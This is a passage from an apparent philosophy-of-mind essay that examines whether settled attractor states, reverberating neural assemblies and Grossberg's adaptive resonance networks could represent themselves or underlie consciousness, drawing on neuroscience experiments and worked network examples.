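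Such an assembly records only whether something happened. Khona and Fiete describe a network that can record a location. Its neurons form a ring, ordered by the direction each one prefers. Neurons with similar preferences excite one another, and all neurons inhibit the others more broadly. A stimulus leaves a bump of activity centred on its direction. Every neuron has the same pattern of connections, so the bump is equally stable at any position and the fixed points form a ring. The network corrects a bump that is too tall or too wide, but not one that noise has shifted around the ring. If the shifts are independent, the typical error grows with the square root of the delay, so it is twice as large after four seconds as after one.

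### Firing during a delay

Fuster and Alexander recorded neurons in monkeys that saw food hidden in one of two places and had to wait before choosing. They reported in 1971 that some neurons in the prefrontal cortex, and in a part of the thalamus connected to it, fired faster during the wait than between trials. The faster firing could have reflected attention or the expectation of food, so the next question was whether it depended on what the monkey had to remember.

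Funahashi, Bruce and Goldman-Rakic (1989) trained monkeys to stare at a central spot while a cue appeared for half a second, usually in one of eight directions. After a delay of one to six seconds the spot disappeared, and the monkey had to look where the cue had been. Of 288 neurons in and around one groove of the prefrontal cortex, 87 changed their firing during the delay, about four-fifths of them only for cues in certain directions. On trials when a neuron's firing did not last through the delay, the monkey was more likely to look in the wrong place.

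Persistent firing doesn't prove that a circuit is an attractor, because another region could be supplying a steady input. Khona and Fiete regard a return to the same state after a disturbance as one of the main signs of an attractor. Inagaki and colleagues (2019) tested for this in mice that had to wait before licking left or right. During the wait, activity in a frontal region that plans the lick moved towards one of two end points, one for each direction. When they briefly disturbed this activity, using light to control genetically modified neurons, it usually still reached the correct end point. Occasionally it reached the other one, and the mouse then licked in the wrong direction.

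This is the same test as pushing the robot's unit away from 0.96. The returns show that the end points behave as attractors, and the wrong licks suggest that the rest of the brain uses the activity to decide which way to lick. On Millikan's or Shea's theory, that use makes the state about the direction. Because the mice could only lick left or right, we can't tell from this task whether any mouse registered that its plan had changed.

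### Memory held in synapses

Mongillo, Barak and Tsodyks (2008) proposed that neurons can hold a short-term memory without firing. When a neuron fires, calcium builds up at its connections to other neurons, and for a while each further spike releases more transmitter. In this model the strength of a connection is proportional to ux, where u is the probability of release and x is the fraction of transmitter still available.

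Suppose u, the fraction of available transmitter that a spike releases, rests at 0.2, and each spike moves it a fifth of the way to 1. Five spikes in quick succession raise it to 0.74. They also use up most of the transmitter, which weakens the connection at first. The supply recovers within about a second, but u takes much longer to fall. If u decays with a time constant of four seconds, it is still 0.45 after three seconds, and the connection is more than twice as strong as it was at rest. The neurons can be quiet in the meantime. When a signal then reaches every neuron in the network, the ones with strengthened connections respond most, and the memory becomes active again.

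Such a network holds the memory in the strengths of its connections rather than in its settled activity. When the network is quiet, its activity is at the same resting fixed point whether it remembers a cue on the left or on the right. We could count the connection strengths as part of the state, but then the state isn't fixed, because u is falling. The silent trace still represents the cue on Shea's theory, since it explains how the animal gets the answer right. So a brain could represent something for several seconds without any settled state that represents it.

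### An assembly as its own reader

The neurobiologist Rafael Malach gives a settled assembly a much larger role. In *Neuronal reflections and subjective awareness*, Malach (2012) begins by estimating that a person can tell trillions of images apart. There are too few neurons for each image to have its own, so he supposes that each neuron responds to many images, perhaps millions. The firing of a single neuron is therefore ambiguous.

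A group of neurons can remove the ambiguity. Suppose one neuron fires for Anna's face, Ben's face and a cup, a second for Anna's face, the cup and a house, and a third for both faces and the house. Only Anna's face makes all three fire. Malach's group estimated that at least a million neurons take part in perceiving any one face, which allows more than enough combinations to tell faces apart.

An experimenter who records from all three neurons can work out that the person sees Anna. Malach asks what inside the brain could do so. In a second chapter, *Neuronal Reflections*, he compares the neurons to letters, which make a word only if a reader understands it. He proposes that the assembly reads itself. Its neurons excite one another so densely that each receives signals, directly or indirectly, that reflect the activity of all of them. A percept arises when this exchange reaches a stable consensus.

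Malach sees that his account invites a regress, because the neurons that respond to the assembly's state also make up that state. He answers that network models can settle, at least for a while, into a pattern in which every neuron both supports the others and depends on them. A chain of neurons that only passes signals forward can't do this, since the early neurons never receive signals from the later ones. In Malach's theory, settling itself therefore helps produce experience.

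He calls the proposal a conjecture and its claim about awareness "still highly controversial", but it has consequences that experiments can check. If neurons signal by the interval between spikes, a neuron whose rate rises from 1 to 5 spikes per second needs at least 200 milliseconds to send one signal, which is slow compared with perception. So the assembly has to fire fast. It also needs dense local connections and has to hold its pattern long enough to reach consensus.

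The weak point is that only the whole pattern identifies Anna, and no neuron in the assembly has the whole pattern. Suppose a neuron has equally strong connections from 1,000 others, and 100 of them are firing. In a simple model the neuron adds up its inputs, so any other 100 would have the same effect on it. Real neurons can distinguish some patterns of input, but their output is still ambiguous. The neuron that responds to Anna, Ben and the cup fires in the same way for all three, before and after the consensus. Malach could say that the whole assembly is the reader, but then reading means only that the pattern helps to produce itself, which the fixed-point equation already states.

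The neurons also correct one another's errors, as the units of a Hopfield network do, so on theories that tie content to use, most of the feedback is about the image. But part of it concerns the assembly. In the model with rates of 0, 10 and 40, a neuron gets enough support to keep firing only if the assembly's rate is above 10. This support is the same whichever face the assembly stands for, so it carries information about how active the assembly is but not about the face. This is the best candidate for self-representation in a reverberating loop. However, the neuron probably responds to the support only because doing so keeps the memory going, not because anything in the brain needs information about whether the assembly is active. The information is also present before the assembly settles, while its rate is still climbing from 12 to 40.

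Malach would resist saying that the assembly represents the stimulus. People see a triangle in figures that contain only three separate corners, and they see vivid images in dreams, so he concludes that the brain creates what we see from its own stored information. He holds that the content of a percept is equivalent to the pattern of active neurons. But someone who looks at the three corners sees a triangle, not a group of neurons. On a same-order theory, the state must also present itself as an experience, and nothing in the exchange between the neurons makes it do so.

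### Recurrent processing and integration

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme explains conscious experience by feedback in the brain, without positing an internal reader. On his recurrent processing theory, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, which extract features and even categories without any experience. Seeing begins when higher areas send signals back to lower ones and the two interact. Frontal areas matter for reporting what one sees but not for seeing it. The feedback carries information about the scene, helping the visual areas work out, for example, which edges belong to an object and which to the background. The theory doesn't require this interaction to settle into a stable state, and doesn't hold that the resulting state represents itself.

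Feedback caused by a representation need not be about it, though the two are easily confused. *Adaptive Skeletal Muscle Action Requires Anticipation and “Conscious Broadcasting”* discusses a related hypothesis, on which a representation becomes conscious only when the brain modules that built it receive feedback "about that representation". Experiments that interrupt feedback can show that it matters for seeing, but not that it is about the representation. The paper also gives a less interesting reason why feedback might matter: conscious representations may need a lot of activation, and feedback supplies some of it.

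Alternatively, circulating activity may matter because other systems can read it. *Why Uncertainty Is Essential for Consciousness* (2025), which draws on global workspace theory and the idea of resonance between layers, argues that a single forward pass leaves no activity behind for other parts of the brain to monitor or redirect. On this view, a loop makes monitoring possible, but other parts of the brain do the monitoring.

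Kriegel's 2007 hypothesis about the brain includes a component that represents the conscious state itself. According to Closer to Truth's *Kriegel’s Cross-Order Self-Representation*, the outward-directed part of the state, the "floor-level" representation, only determines what the experience is of. The state is conscious because of its higher-order part and the integration of the two. Kriegel looks for the higher-order part mainly in the prefrontal cortex. He predicts that neither the prefrontal nor the sensory cortex is enough alone, and that the two have to be integrated, for example by firing in synchrony.

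If Kriegel is right, someone who sees a tomato has activity in the visual cortex that is about the tomato, and prefrontal activity that is about the visual activity. Synchrony ties the two together but isn't about either. It doesn't require a settled state, and neurons that fire together in a rhythm are repeating a cycle. It also makes Levine's objection more concrete, since the two regions remain separate even when they fire in step, and the prefrontal one could presumably be active without the visual one. Closer to Truth mentions another problem for both Kriegel's theory and higher-order theories, which is that damage to the prefrontal cortex seems to leave much of conscious experience intact.

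### Memory for unseen targets

If reverberation produces experience, people should be aware of whatever their brains hold by persistent firing. Soto and colleagues (2011) briefly showed people a striped patch and asked about its orientation five seconds later. Even when people reported not seeing the patch, they did slightly better than chance. Some brain-imaging studies have since suggested that prefrontal activity supports such memories. If they are right, activity can persist without experience, which would be a serious problem for the idea.

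Trübutschek, Marti and colleagues (2017), in *A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity*, found a larger effect and proposed a different explanation. They flashed a square in one of 20 positions, followed it with a mask that made it hard to see, and 2.5 to 4 seconds later asked participants where it had been. Participants also rated how well they had seen it. They chose the exact position on 69% of trials when they saw the square and on 22% when they reported not seeing it, compared with 5% expected from guessing. After the full four seconds, they still chose the exact position of unseen squares 21% of the time.

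The participants might have seen some of these squares faintly and called them unseen, or guessed at once and consciously remembered the guess. To test these possibilities, the researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields. When participants saw the square, rhythms between 8 and 30 cycles per second weakened and stayed weak for the whole delay. This did not happen when they didn't see it, even on trials when they chose the right position. Information about the position of an unseen square disappeared from the recordings after about half a second, and the position participants would eventually choose did not appear in the recordings until they had to respond.

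The researchers then simulated the experiment with a ring network whose connections strengthen for a few seconds, as in the model by Mongillo and colleagues. After a weak mask, the network's bump of activity came back by itself several times during the delay. A stronger mask left the network silent, but a general signal at the end still brought back roughly the right position. When the researchers added random noise and set the mask strength near the border between these two outcomes, the bump came back by itself in 2,035 of 4,000 runs, and the network stayed silent in the rest.

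If the simulation is right, conscious and unconscious memories share the same synaptic storage, but the assembly reignites during the delay only for conscious ones. This fits the idea that experience accompanies reverberation, but not that it accompanies a settled state, because information about the position came and went during the delay even for squares that participants saw. A second experiment, however, does fit a drifting bump of activity. Participants remembered the positions of seen squares less precisely after four seconds than immediately, whereas for unseen squares the delay made no detectable difference.

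The evidence has weaknesses. *Working Memory and Consciousness* (2018) points out that the study still relies on people's own reports of what they saw, which was the main complaint about earlier work. Magnetic recordings also add up the activity of many thousands of neurons, so a small assembly could keep firing undetected. When participants correctly located an unseen square, the recordings showed a hint of its position during the delay, but it wasn't statistically significant. *Modelling the simultaneous encoding/serial experience theory of the perceptual moment* doubts that such fleeting stimuli could change synapses at all. But that doubt concerns lasting changes of the kind Hebb described, while the changes in this model need only a few spikes.

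In *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory*, Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene (2019) had 38 people remember two flashed positions and their order for 2.5 seconds, and concluded that the order can be retained without awareness. *Make the Unconscious Explicit to Boost the Science of Consciousness* describes another experiment by Trübutschek's group, in which participants mentally rotated the remembered position and did better than chance even for unseen squares. The group had expected that people couldn't manipulate a silent memory, because it has no ongoing activity to transform. During the rotation, however, the sustained weakening of brain rhythms that had marked seen squares also appeared for unseen ones. Storing a position may not need an active assembly, but manipulating it apparently does, and the participants may have become conscious of a guess while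 rotating it.

### Activity that lasts as long as an experience

Memory experiments test whether activity can outlast a stimulus, but experiments can also test whether activity lasts as long as the experience while the stimulus stays in view. The Cogitate consortium, a group of laboratories, ran such a test with 256 people to compare integrated information theory with global neuronal workspace theory. According to the workspace theory, a perception becomes conscious when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex amplifies it and makes it available across the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what each theory predicted.

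In *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) showed participants faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Integrated information theory predicted that activity in the back of the cortex would last as long as the picture was shown. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when the picture appeared and another when it vanished, with the content stored without sustained activity in between. The most direct evidence came from patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains.

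| | Back of the cortex | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes | 657 | 655 |
| Responded to pictures | 194 | 123 |
| Showed the predicted pattern over time | 25 | 0 |

The 25 electrodes whose activity lasted as long as the picture passed the test agreed for integrated information theory, but they were a small minority. Of 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only 8 stayed active for as long as the face was on the screen. Most responded briefly when it appeared. The pattern of activity across electrodes distinguished faces from objects for as long as the picture was shown, but information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, while the face was still visible. If a settled pattern of firing carried the whole content of the experience, that information should have lasted too, unless the electrodes failed to detect it.

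Even the activity at the 25 electrodes is not evidence of reverberation, because the picture was still on the screen and its steady input could have kept those neurons firing without any loop. To show that a loop sustains the activity, researchers would have to remove the picture or disturb the neurons, as Inagaki and colleagues did in mice.

Integrated information theory also predicted that areas in the back of the cortex would stay synchronised throughout the experience, but the recordings showed only brief synchrony. The burst that the workspace theory predicted at the end didn't appear, even though the participants must have noticed the picture vanish. Ferrante and colleagues think the findings on timing may also bear on theories that locate experience in local recurrent activity, such as Lamme's. The results are mixed for those theories, since some activity lasted but most did not. According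 to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, the consortium declined to judge the two theories it tested, and supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data.

The same experiment bears on Kriegel's hypothesis, which also requires the prefrontal and visual areas to work together. The synchrony measure chosen in advance showed no sign of the predicted link between them. An exploratory analysis using a different measure did show one, at about the time the workspace theory predicted. But both analyses tested whether links were stronger for faces than for objects, or the reverse. Under Kriegel's hypothesis, the integration that makes a state conscious is present whatever the person sees, so a comparison between two seen pictures would cancel it out. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing seen pictures with unseen ones.

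A more awkward result for Kriegel is that the prefrontal electrodes carried information about a picture's category but none about which individual face or object it showed, or which way a face was turned. This is compatible with the 2007 hypothesis, in which the floor-level representation supplies the details of an experience. It is harder to reconcile with his 2009 book, in which the way a state represents itself determines what the experience is like. If that representation is in the prefrontal cortex, it ought to include which way the face is turned. Kriegel could place the self-representing part somewhere else, or argue that the electrodes missed it because they sampled only part of the cortex and did not record single neurons. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out plans to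 test the same two theories in monkeys and mice, where researchers can record from single neurons far more widely.

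## Adaptive resonance theory and its claim about consciousness

The neurons in a reverberating assembly support one another, but nothing checks their shared pattern against the stimulus. Adaptive resonance theory (ART), which Stephen Grossberg, a mathematician and neuroscientist at Boston University, introduced in 1976, is built around such a check. In ART, a loop of activity between two layers lasts only if the network's expectation fits its input. Grossberg also holds that every conscious state involves a loop of this kind.

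ART began as a theory of learning. A network that changes fast enough to learn a new face may overwrite the faces it has already learned, but protecting its old memories may prevent it from forming new ones. Grossberg calls this the stability–plasticity dilemma. His solution is to let an input change a memory only if the two are already similar enough.

### One cycle of the network

Brito da Silva, Elnabarawy and Wunsch (2019), in *A Survey of Adaptive Resonance Theory Neural Network Models for Engineering Applications*, describe the simplest version, ART 1, which Gail Carpenter and Grossberg published in 1987. It has a layer of feature units and a layer of category units, all of which are either on or off, and an orienting subsystem that accepts or rejects the network's choice of category.

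1. The input switches on the units for its features.
2. The features send signals to the categories, and the category that receives the strongest signal wins.
3. The winner sends back its expectation, the set of features it has learned.
4. The feature layer keeps only the features that appear in both the input and the expectation.
5. If enough of the input's features survive, the two layers keep exciting each other and the category learns. This is resonance. If too few survive, the orienting subsystem shuts the category off, which is a reset, and the search returns to step 2 without it.

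The match rule defines "enough":

M = |x ∩ w| / |x|

Here x is the input, w is the expectation, and the bars count the features that are on. The network resonates if M is at least the vigilance, a threshold between 0 and 1. Suppose the input is 11110 and the expectation is 11000. They share two features and the input has four, so the match M is 0.5. The network resonates at vigilance 0.4 and resets at 0.7.

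The table gives the result for several possible expectations when the input is 11110.

| Expectation | Shared features | Match | Vigilance 0.4 | Vigilance 0.7 | Expectation after a resonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00011 | 1 | 0.25 | Reset | Reset | – |
| 11000 | 2 | 0.50 | Resonance | Reset | 11000 |
| 11001 | 2 | 0.50 | Resonance | Reset | 11000 |
| 11100 | 3 | 0.75 | Resonance | Resonance | 11100 |
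| 11111 | 4 | 1.00 | Resonance | Resonance | 11110 |

Extra features in the expectation don't lower the match, because the rule divides only by the number of features in the input. Learning then removes them, since the new expectation is whatever the input and the old expectation have in common. An expectation can therefore lose features but never regain them. One that starts with five can change at most five times, which keeps old memories stable.

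The last row of the table shows how the network learns something new. An unused category is always available, and it passes the test for any input because it expects every feature. The network chooses the category with the largest signal, which is the number of shared features multiplied by L/(L − 1 + |w|), where L is a constant above 1 and |w| is the number of features the category expects. If L is 1.5, the input 11110 gives a signal of 1.2 to the category that expects 11000 and 1.09 to the unused category. The first category wins but fails the test at vigilance 0.7 and drops out, so the unused one learns 11110. If the same input returns, the new category gets 1.33, wins at once and matches perfectly.

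Resonance in this network is a form of settling. At vigilance 0.4, the feature layer ends up holding 11000. That pattern still activates the same category most strongly, and the category's expectation preserves 11000, so the exchange between the two layers has reached a fixed point. The layers would hold the same pattern at vigilance 0.7 if no reset occurred. Whether the pattern survives depends on how it compares with the input, which still has four active features. In ART, the orienting subsystem detects a mismatch between the two, whereas a plain Hopfield network has no units that record a disagreement between its cue and its estimates.

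Grossberg (2019), in *The resonant brain*, defines a resonance in the brain as a state in which neurons amplify and synchronise one another's firing through excitatory feedback, while the brain matches incoming signals against expectations. An expectation prepares cells for the features it includes and inhibits the other cells, but it can't make feature cells fire by itself. *Resonant Cholinergic Dynamics in Cognitive and Motor Decision-Making* gives the example of someone who stands to win $10,000 for finding a blue glass. The expectation helps him detect the glass faster and more vigorously, but it shouldn't make him see one that isn't there.

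A resonance in the brain can also wear itself out. In the equations that Grossberg (2021), in *Attention*, gives for all his models, the transmitter y at a connection follows

dy/dt = H(K − y) − L f(x) y

The first term refills the supply towards K, and the second uses it up at a rate that grows with the signal f(x). (This L is a different constant from the one above.) For a steady signal, y settles at HK/(H + L f(x)). If L f(x) is four times H, the supply falls to a fifth of its maximum, and the feedback that sustains the resonance weakens with it. So the state lasts for a while but the equations don't make it permanent.

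### All conscious states are resonant

Grossberg's central claim is that "all conscious states are resonant states", which he traces to a 1980 paper. He doesn't claim that all resonant states are conscious. In a reply to critics, *A Unified Neural Theory of Conscious Seeing, Hearing, Feeling, and Knowing*, Grossberg (2020) names two kinds of resonance that stay unconscious. One links the parietal and prefrontal cortex and helps release suitable thoughts and actions. The other links the hippocampus with the neighbouring entorhinal cortex and stabilises what an animal learns about places. He says neither can become conscious because neither includes detectors for features that come from the senses or from internal sources such as emotion. Many processes that control movement don't resonate, so on his theory they are unconscious too.

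Grossberg holds that other resonances do support experience, and he assigns a kind of experience to each. *Explaining Conscious Experience with Brain Resonance*, INNS's summary of a lecture on his 2017 paper about the hard problem of consciousness, gives the same list as *Neural network models of autonomous adaptive intelligence and artificial general intelligence* (Grossberg, 2025).

| Resonance | What it supports |
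|---|---|
| Surface–shroud | Seeing objects and scenes |
| Feature–category | Recognising objects and scenes |
| Stream–shroud | Hearing sounds |
| Spectral–pitch-and-timbre | Recognising the sources of sounds |
| Item–list | Recognising speech and language |
| Cognitive–emotional | Having feelings and recognising their sources |

The five-feature network is a simplified version of the resonance in the second row, which concerns knowing what one sees. Seeing depends on the resonance in the first row, which involves a shroud, a region of spatial attention that fits the shape of an object's surface. Grossberg places this resonance between V4, a visual area, and the posterior parietal cortex. In his account, when someone looks at a familiar cup, the two resonances synchronise, and the person both sees the cup and knows what it is. His 2021 book, *Conscious Mind, Resonant Brain*, brings these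 models together for general readers. According to the Hariri Institute's *BU Professor Stephen Grossberg Publishes New Book on Creativity*, a book he published in 2026 extends the account to art, music and meaning.

Grossberg also proposes a function for consciousness. The image on the retina has gaps at the blind spot and behind blood vessels, and the brain fills them in over several stages. Someone who reached for an object using an early stage might miss it. Grossberg proposes that resonance begins at the stage where the representation of the object's surface is complete, and marks that stage as good enough to act on.

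It is less clear whether Grossberg thinks any condition is sufficient for consciousness. Closer To Truth's *Grossberg's Adaptive Resonance Theory* condenses his view into three laws, the second of which is that *only* resonances with feature-based representations can become conscious. This adds a second necessary condition but still allows a resonance with such features to be unconscious. When he describes vision, however, he writes as if the resonance were enough to make the surface conscious.

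The second condition separates conscious resonances from unconscious ones by their sensory content. Both kinds are self-sustaining loops that stabilise learning. So a same-order theorist who thinks that being in such a loop makes a state represent itself faces the same problem with the resonance in the hippocampus as with Armstrong's driver on automatic pilot.

### The evidence and its critics

Grossberg says that ART explains hundreds of experiments and that later work has supported scores of its predictions. Most of this evidence concerns learning, attention and perception, and much less of it bears on whether resonance makes a state conscious.

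A model that Grossberg and Massimiliano Versace published in 2008 predicts that a good match between input and expectation produces fast gamma oscillations, and a large mismatch produces slower beta oscillations. Grossberg cites later recordings from the visual areas V1 and V4 and from the hippocampus as support. If he is right about the recordings, they are good evidence that brains compare signals with expectations in roughly the way ART describes. But the hippocampus takes part in one of the resonances that he calls unconscious. Gamma oscillations seem to accompany matching there too, so they can't be what distinguishes conscious matching from unconscious matching.

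He also reports that a 2008 experiment confirmed his 1991 prediction that the brain area MT, which responds to motion, gets its precise information about depth from the area V2. When Ponce, Lomber and Born temporarily cooled V2, cells in MT gave only coarse estimates of depth but still signalled direction precisely. The precise depth estimates returned when V2 warmed up. This is an impressive result for his model of vision, but the model could be right about where MT gets its information even if resonance had nothing to do with conscious experience.

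Simulations of what people see bear more directly on the claim about consciousness. Grossberg's group has modelled binocular rivalry, in which the two eyes receive different images and the viewer sees them alternately, as well as change blindness, masking and many illusions. The models' surfaces have much the same properties as the surfaces that people report seeing. *How the venetian blind percept emerges from the laminar cortical dynamics*, by Cao and Grossberg (2014), gives this close match as the reason for taking "the liberty" of calling the surfaces conscious percepts, but says that the model is not enough to represent the dynamics behind a conscious percept. Such simulations show that a circuit can compute what people see, but not that the resonance, rather than the computed surface, makes the difference between seeing and not seeing.

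Brain damage provides a more direct test. Many people with damage to the parietal cortex neglect one side of space and seem unaware of things there, although their eyes work normally. Grossberg attributes such disorders to resonances that fail or weaken, and his theory implies that losing the parietal half of a surface–shroud resonance should impair conscious seeing. But any theory on which seeing requires attention makes the same prediction, even without resonance.

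When a cough covers a speech sound in a word, listeners often hear the missing sound anyway, an effect called phoneme restoration. Grossberg and Sohrob Kazerounian simulated it in 2011 with an ART model, in which feedback from learned sequences picks the expected sound out of the noise. They also presented simulations in which an older model, TRACE, failed to produce the effect. Magnuson disputed the comparison in *Phoneme restoration and empirical coverage of interactive activation and adaptive resonance models* (2015), and Grossberg and Kazerounian replied under the same title in 2016. TRACE also has feedback from words to sounds, so their disagreement is partly about what kind of feedback the brain uses. Other models of speech have no such feedback and combine knowledge of words with the sound only when listeners decide what they heard. Restoration therefore supports Grossberg's claim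 about consciousness only if ART's kind of feedback changes what listeners experience, not just what they decide they heard.

A broader criticism applies to every theory that ties consciousness to loops. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard Criteria for Empirical Theories of Consciousness*, proposed tests that any such theory should pass and compared 13 theories. One test relies on the fact that a network with loops that runs for a fixed number of steps can be unfolded into a network without loops, with one layer per step and the same outputs. The five-feature network has only 32 possible inputs, so with learning switched off, even a table with 32 rows would give the same answers. If a system with loops and one without would give the same reports about their experiences, those reports can't show that the loops matter.

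Grossberg replies that a function can have many physical implementations, but a rich enough combination of functions can't. ART circuits combine learning, expectation, attention, resonance and synchrony, and he says that no feedforward network can reproduce the combination. That claim is too strong. If the network learns, its output depends on every input it has received, so the table needs a row for each possible history. Three successive inputs already give 32³, or 32,768, histories. The table soon becomes too large to build, but it is finite for any fixed number of inputs. A better reply would be that behaviour isn't the only evidence. Electrodes would detect gamma rhythms in the network with loops but not in the table, although someone would still have to show that the rhythms accompany experience.

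Doerig and his co-authors also ask what a theory implies about very small networks. Grossberg calls the division into small and large networks unhelpful, because a conscious brain needs several stages of processing in a particular order. He needs this condition in addition to resonance. Engineers have used ART networks to classify radar and sonar signals and to control mobile robots. These networks resonate and get their features from something like a sense organ, so without the extra condition it would be hard to rule them out as conscious. Thermostats raised the same difficulty for fixed points, but Grossberg is better placed to answer it because he never claimed that resonance was enough.

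His reply also relies on a 1980 thought experiment about how a system could correct its own coding errors in a changing world if no individual cell can detect them. From a few everyday facts, and using only quantities that cells can compute locally, he derives ART circuits and concludes that they are the only solution. Even if they are, the derivation is about learning, which the unconscious resonance in the hippocampus also stabilises. So a system could apparently solve the problem without any experience.

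### Whether the comparison is about the network

Resonance does add a test that plain settling lacks. An expectation can fail to match the input, and the network responds to the mismatch, whereas a fixed point always matches itself. Brito da Silva and his co-authors describe a category as a hypothesis and the match as the network's confidence in it. This makes resonance a strong starting point for anyone who wants a state to keep track of its own reliability, as Dretske's theory would allow.

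The obvious objection is that both sides of the comparison are about the stimulus. The input records which features are present, and the expectation records which features things of a certain kind have. A birdwatcher who compares a bird with a field guide's picture of a robin, and finds that the breast is the wrong colour, learns that the bird isn't a robin but learns nothing about himself. A mismatch in ART could likewise mean only that the stimulus doesn't belong to the expected category.

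The reset acts on the network's own choice of category, not on the stimulus. It shuts off that choice and starts a search for another. On Millikan's theory, what the reset signal means depends on the system that uses it, which is the category layer. Dropping the present choice is the right response only if the choice fits the input badly, so the signal plausibly means that the active category doesn't fit. That content is partly about the world and partly about a state of the network. It can also be wrong, since a noisy orienting subsystem could reset a category that fits well. In Grossberg's neural models, the signal goes to all the categories and shuts off whichever is active. Its content is therefore something like "the present choice is wrong", and it picks out the choice much as "this very state" would.

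I think this reply succeeds, but it doesn't give the same-order theorist what he needs.

A network with this signal therefore represents something about its own state. But one part of the network represents another, as in higher-order theories rather than same-order ones. The signal also doesn't coincide with experience on Grossberg's account, because the orienting subsystem sends it only when the match fails, and he places experience in the resonance that forms when the match succeeds.

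Silence from the orienting subsystem can indicate an acceptable match, as a defender could answer, much as silence in a Hopfield network can indicate an unfamiliar cue. But it does so only if a bad enough match would cause a reset. At vigilance 0, no reset ever occurs. The input 11110 still selects the category whose template is 11000, the feature layer still keeps 11000, and the two layers still sustain each other's activity. The resonance is the same as at vigilance 0.4, but the silence no longer indicates anything about the match. If experience comes with resonance, it would be there whether or not anything had checked the category.

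Grossberg's idea that resonance marks a surface as good enough to act on is more useful to a same-order theorist, because it puts the assessment in the resonance itself. The parietal cortex helps guide the eyes and hands, and a reach is more likely to succeed if the surface representation it relies on is complete. On theories that tie content to use, the resonance could then represent both that an object is in a certain place and that this representation of it is ready for use.

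If the resonance marks a surface as ready, it should vary with the condition of the surface. In Grossberg's account it seems to depend on the stage of processing instead, since it starts at V4. If V4 and the parietal cortex resonated just as strongly when a surface still had a gap in it, the resonance would carry no information about whether that surface was ready. An experimenter could show people objects whose surfaces the visual system struggles to complete, and measure whether the synchrony between the two areas weakens and whether people hesitate to reach. If both happened, the resonance would be a good candidate for a state that represents its own readiness. It would still not satisfy Kriegel's theory, which also requires the state to present itself as an experience.

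## Metastable and chaotic activity as rivals to settled states

Grossberg ties experience to resonant states, but even these don't last, because the transmitter that sustains them runs down. Some theorists still tie experience to settled network states. Others tie it to activity that never settles, and if they are right, a fixed point is not a conscious state, even if it represents itself.

### The case for stable states

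In 1986 David Rumelhart, Paul Smolensky, James McClelland and Geoffrey Hinton modelled thinking with networks that settle into an interpretation of their input. Their network for the Necker cube, a line drawing that people see as a cube facing one way or the other, had a stable state for each way of seeing it. They suggested that relatively stable states dominate the contents of consciousness, so that a train of thought is a sequence of interpretations.

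O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, point out that Rumelhart and his co-authors equated the contents of consciousness with the average activity of many units over a few hundred milliseconds. This definition does not require stability, because the average covers a changing series of patterns if the network relaxes slowly. Smolensky, writing alone in 1988, tied conscious contents to patterns that last relatively long and extend over large regions, but he denied that such patterns were enough for consciousness.

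In the mid-1990s, Donald Mathis and Michael Mozer proposed a function for settling into attractors. In their simulations, a module quickly maps its input to a rough answer and then settles into a nearby attractor. They proposed that these persistent states are the conscious ones. Settling removed noise and forced the network to decide, which helped it keep moving towards a solution. They set aside the question of why any state should feel like something, so their theory is about which information is conscious.

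O'Brien and Opie, two philosophers at the University of Adelaide, go further. They hold that an experience simply is a stable pattern of activity in a real neural network, in which the neurons fire together at constant rates. They call this a vehicle theory because it explains experience by what a representation is, not by what the brain does with it. On their view, information that a network stores only in its connection strengths is unconscious.

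Their main argument is that only a stable pattern can represent anything explicitly. A neuron has no firing rate at an instant, only over a stretch of time. If its spikes come 20 milliseconds apart, it fires 50 times a second. If the gaps are 20, 35 and 12 milliseconds, it has not yet settled into a rate, and until the neurons do, the network has no definite pattern that could carry content. They add that a network can settle only if its inputs are steady, so unstable activity couldn't guide coherent action. Neurons fire at random in dreamless sleep, and the absence of stable patterns would explain why that activity produces no experience.

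The main argument for settled states does not show that activity must settle to have a definite pattern. A car that is speeding up has a definite average speed over every second, and a group of neurons whose rates are rising has a definite average rate over every few tens of milliseconds. These averages form a pattern that changes over time.

Several researchers whose replies were published with the article asked why a theory of something as fluid as experience should exclude changing activity. O'Brien and Opie answered that real networks can settle many times a second, so the stream of experience may be a rapid series of stable states. Others objected that "constant" means nothing without a time scale, and O'Brien and Opie agreed and suggested tens of milliseconds. Daniel Dennett and Chris Westbury argued that one network might sample another in a way that finds a constant pattern where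 there is none, so stability depends partly on the sampler. O'Brien and Opie called this worry idle because connectionists already assume that networks need stable input. That assumption doesn't answer the objection, since input that only looked stable to the receiving network would work just as well.

Velmans (1999), in *Neural activation, information, and phenomenal consciousness*, objected that unconscious representations can also be explicit, in the sense of being well formed and having effects. Recordings by Trübutschek and colleagues strengthen this objection, because the brain's magnetic fields carried information about an unseen square's position for about half a second. If any of the activity carrying it was constant for a few tens of milliseconds, O'Brien and Opie's theory implies an experience that the participants denied having. O'Brien and Opie can accept this, because on their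 view an experience can occur in one network without reaching the networks that produce reports, but then reports can't count against the theory.

Even if the theory is right, a stable pattern needn't represent itself. O'Brien and Opie suggest that a pattern gets its content from a match between the structure of a network's patterns and the structure of something in the world. Stability makes the pattern definite enough to take part in that match, but the pattern represents something outside the network.

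Jameson (2014), in *Acausality and the Machian Mind*, comes closer to making the fixed point about itself. He proposes that the fixed-point attractors of networks like Hopfield's correspond to conscious moments, and leaves open where consciousness comes from. His strongest argument is that the memories we know of come from conscious moments and a Hopfield network remembers by settling, so a moment that is already a kind of recollection should be easy to recollect later. But a network can store a pattern without ever having settled into it, as the six-unit network did with A and B. Seeing a new face for the first time also can't be the recall of an attractor, because experience has not yet built one for that face.

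He also holds that to know something is to sense a stable fixed point. Small disturbances push the state away and the dynamics bring it back, which contrasts the state with neighbouring states. But returning to the fixed point removes the evidence of the push, so something else would have to do the sensing.

Jameson suggests that the strongest relation a network can have is between the self and the self of a moment ago. But a state and its successor are two states, and a changing state is related to its predecessor as definitely as an unchanging one.

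### Patterns that last without being stable

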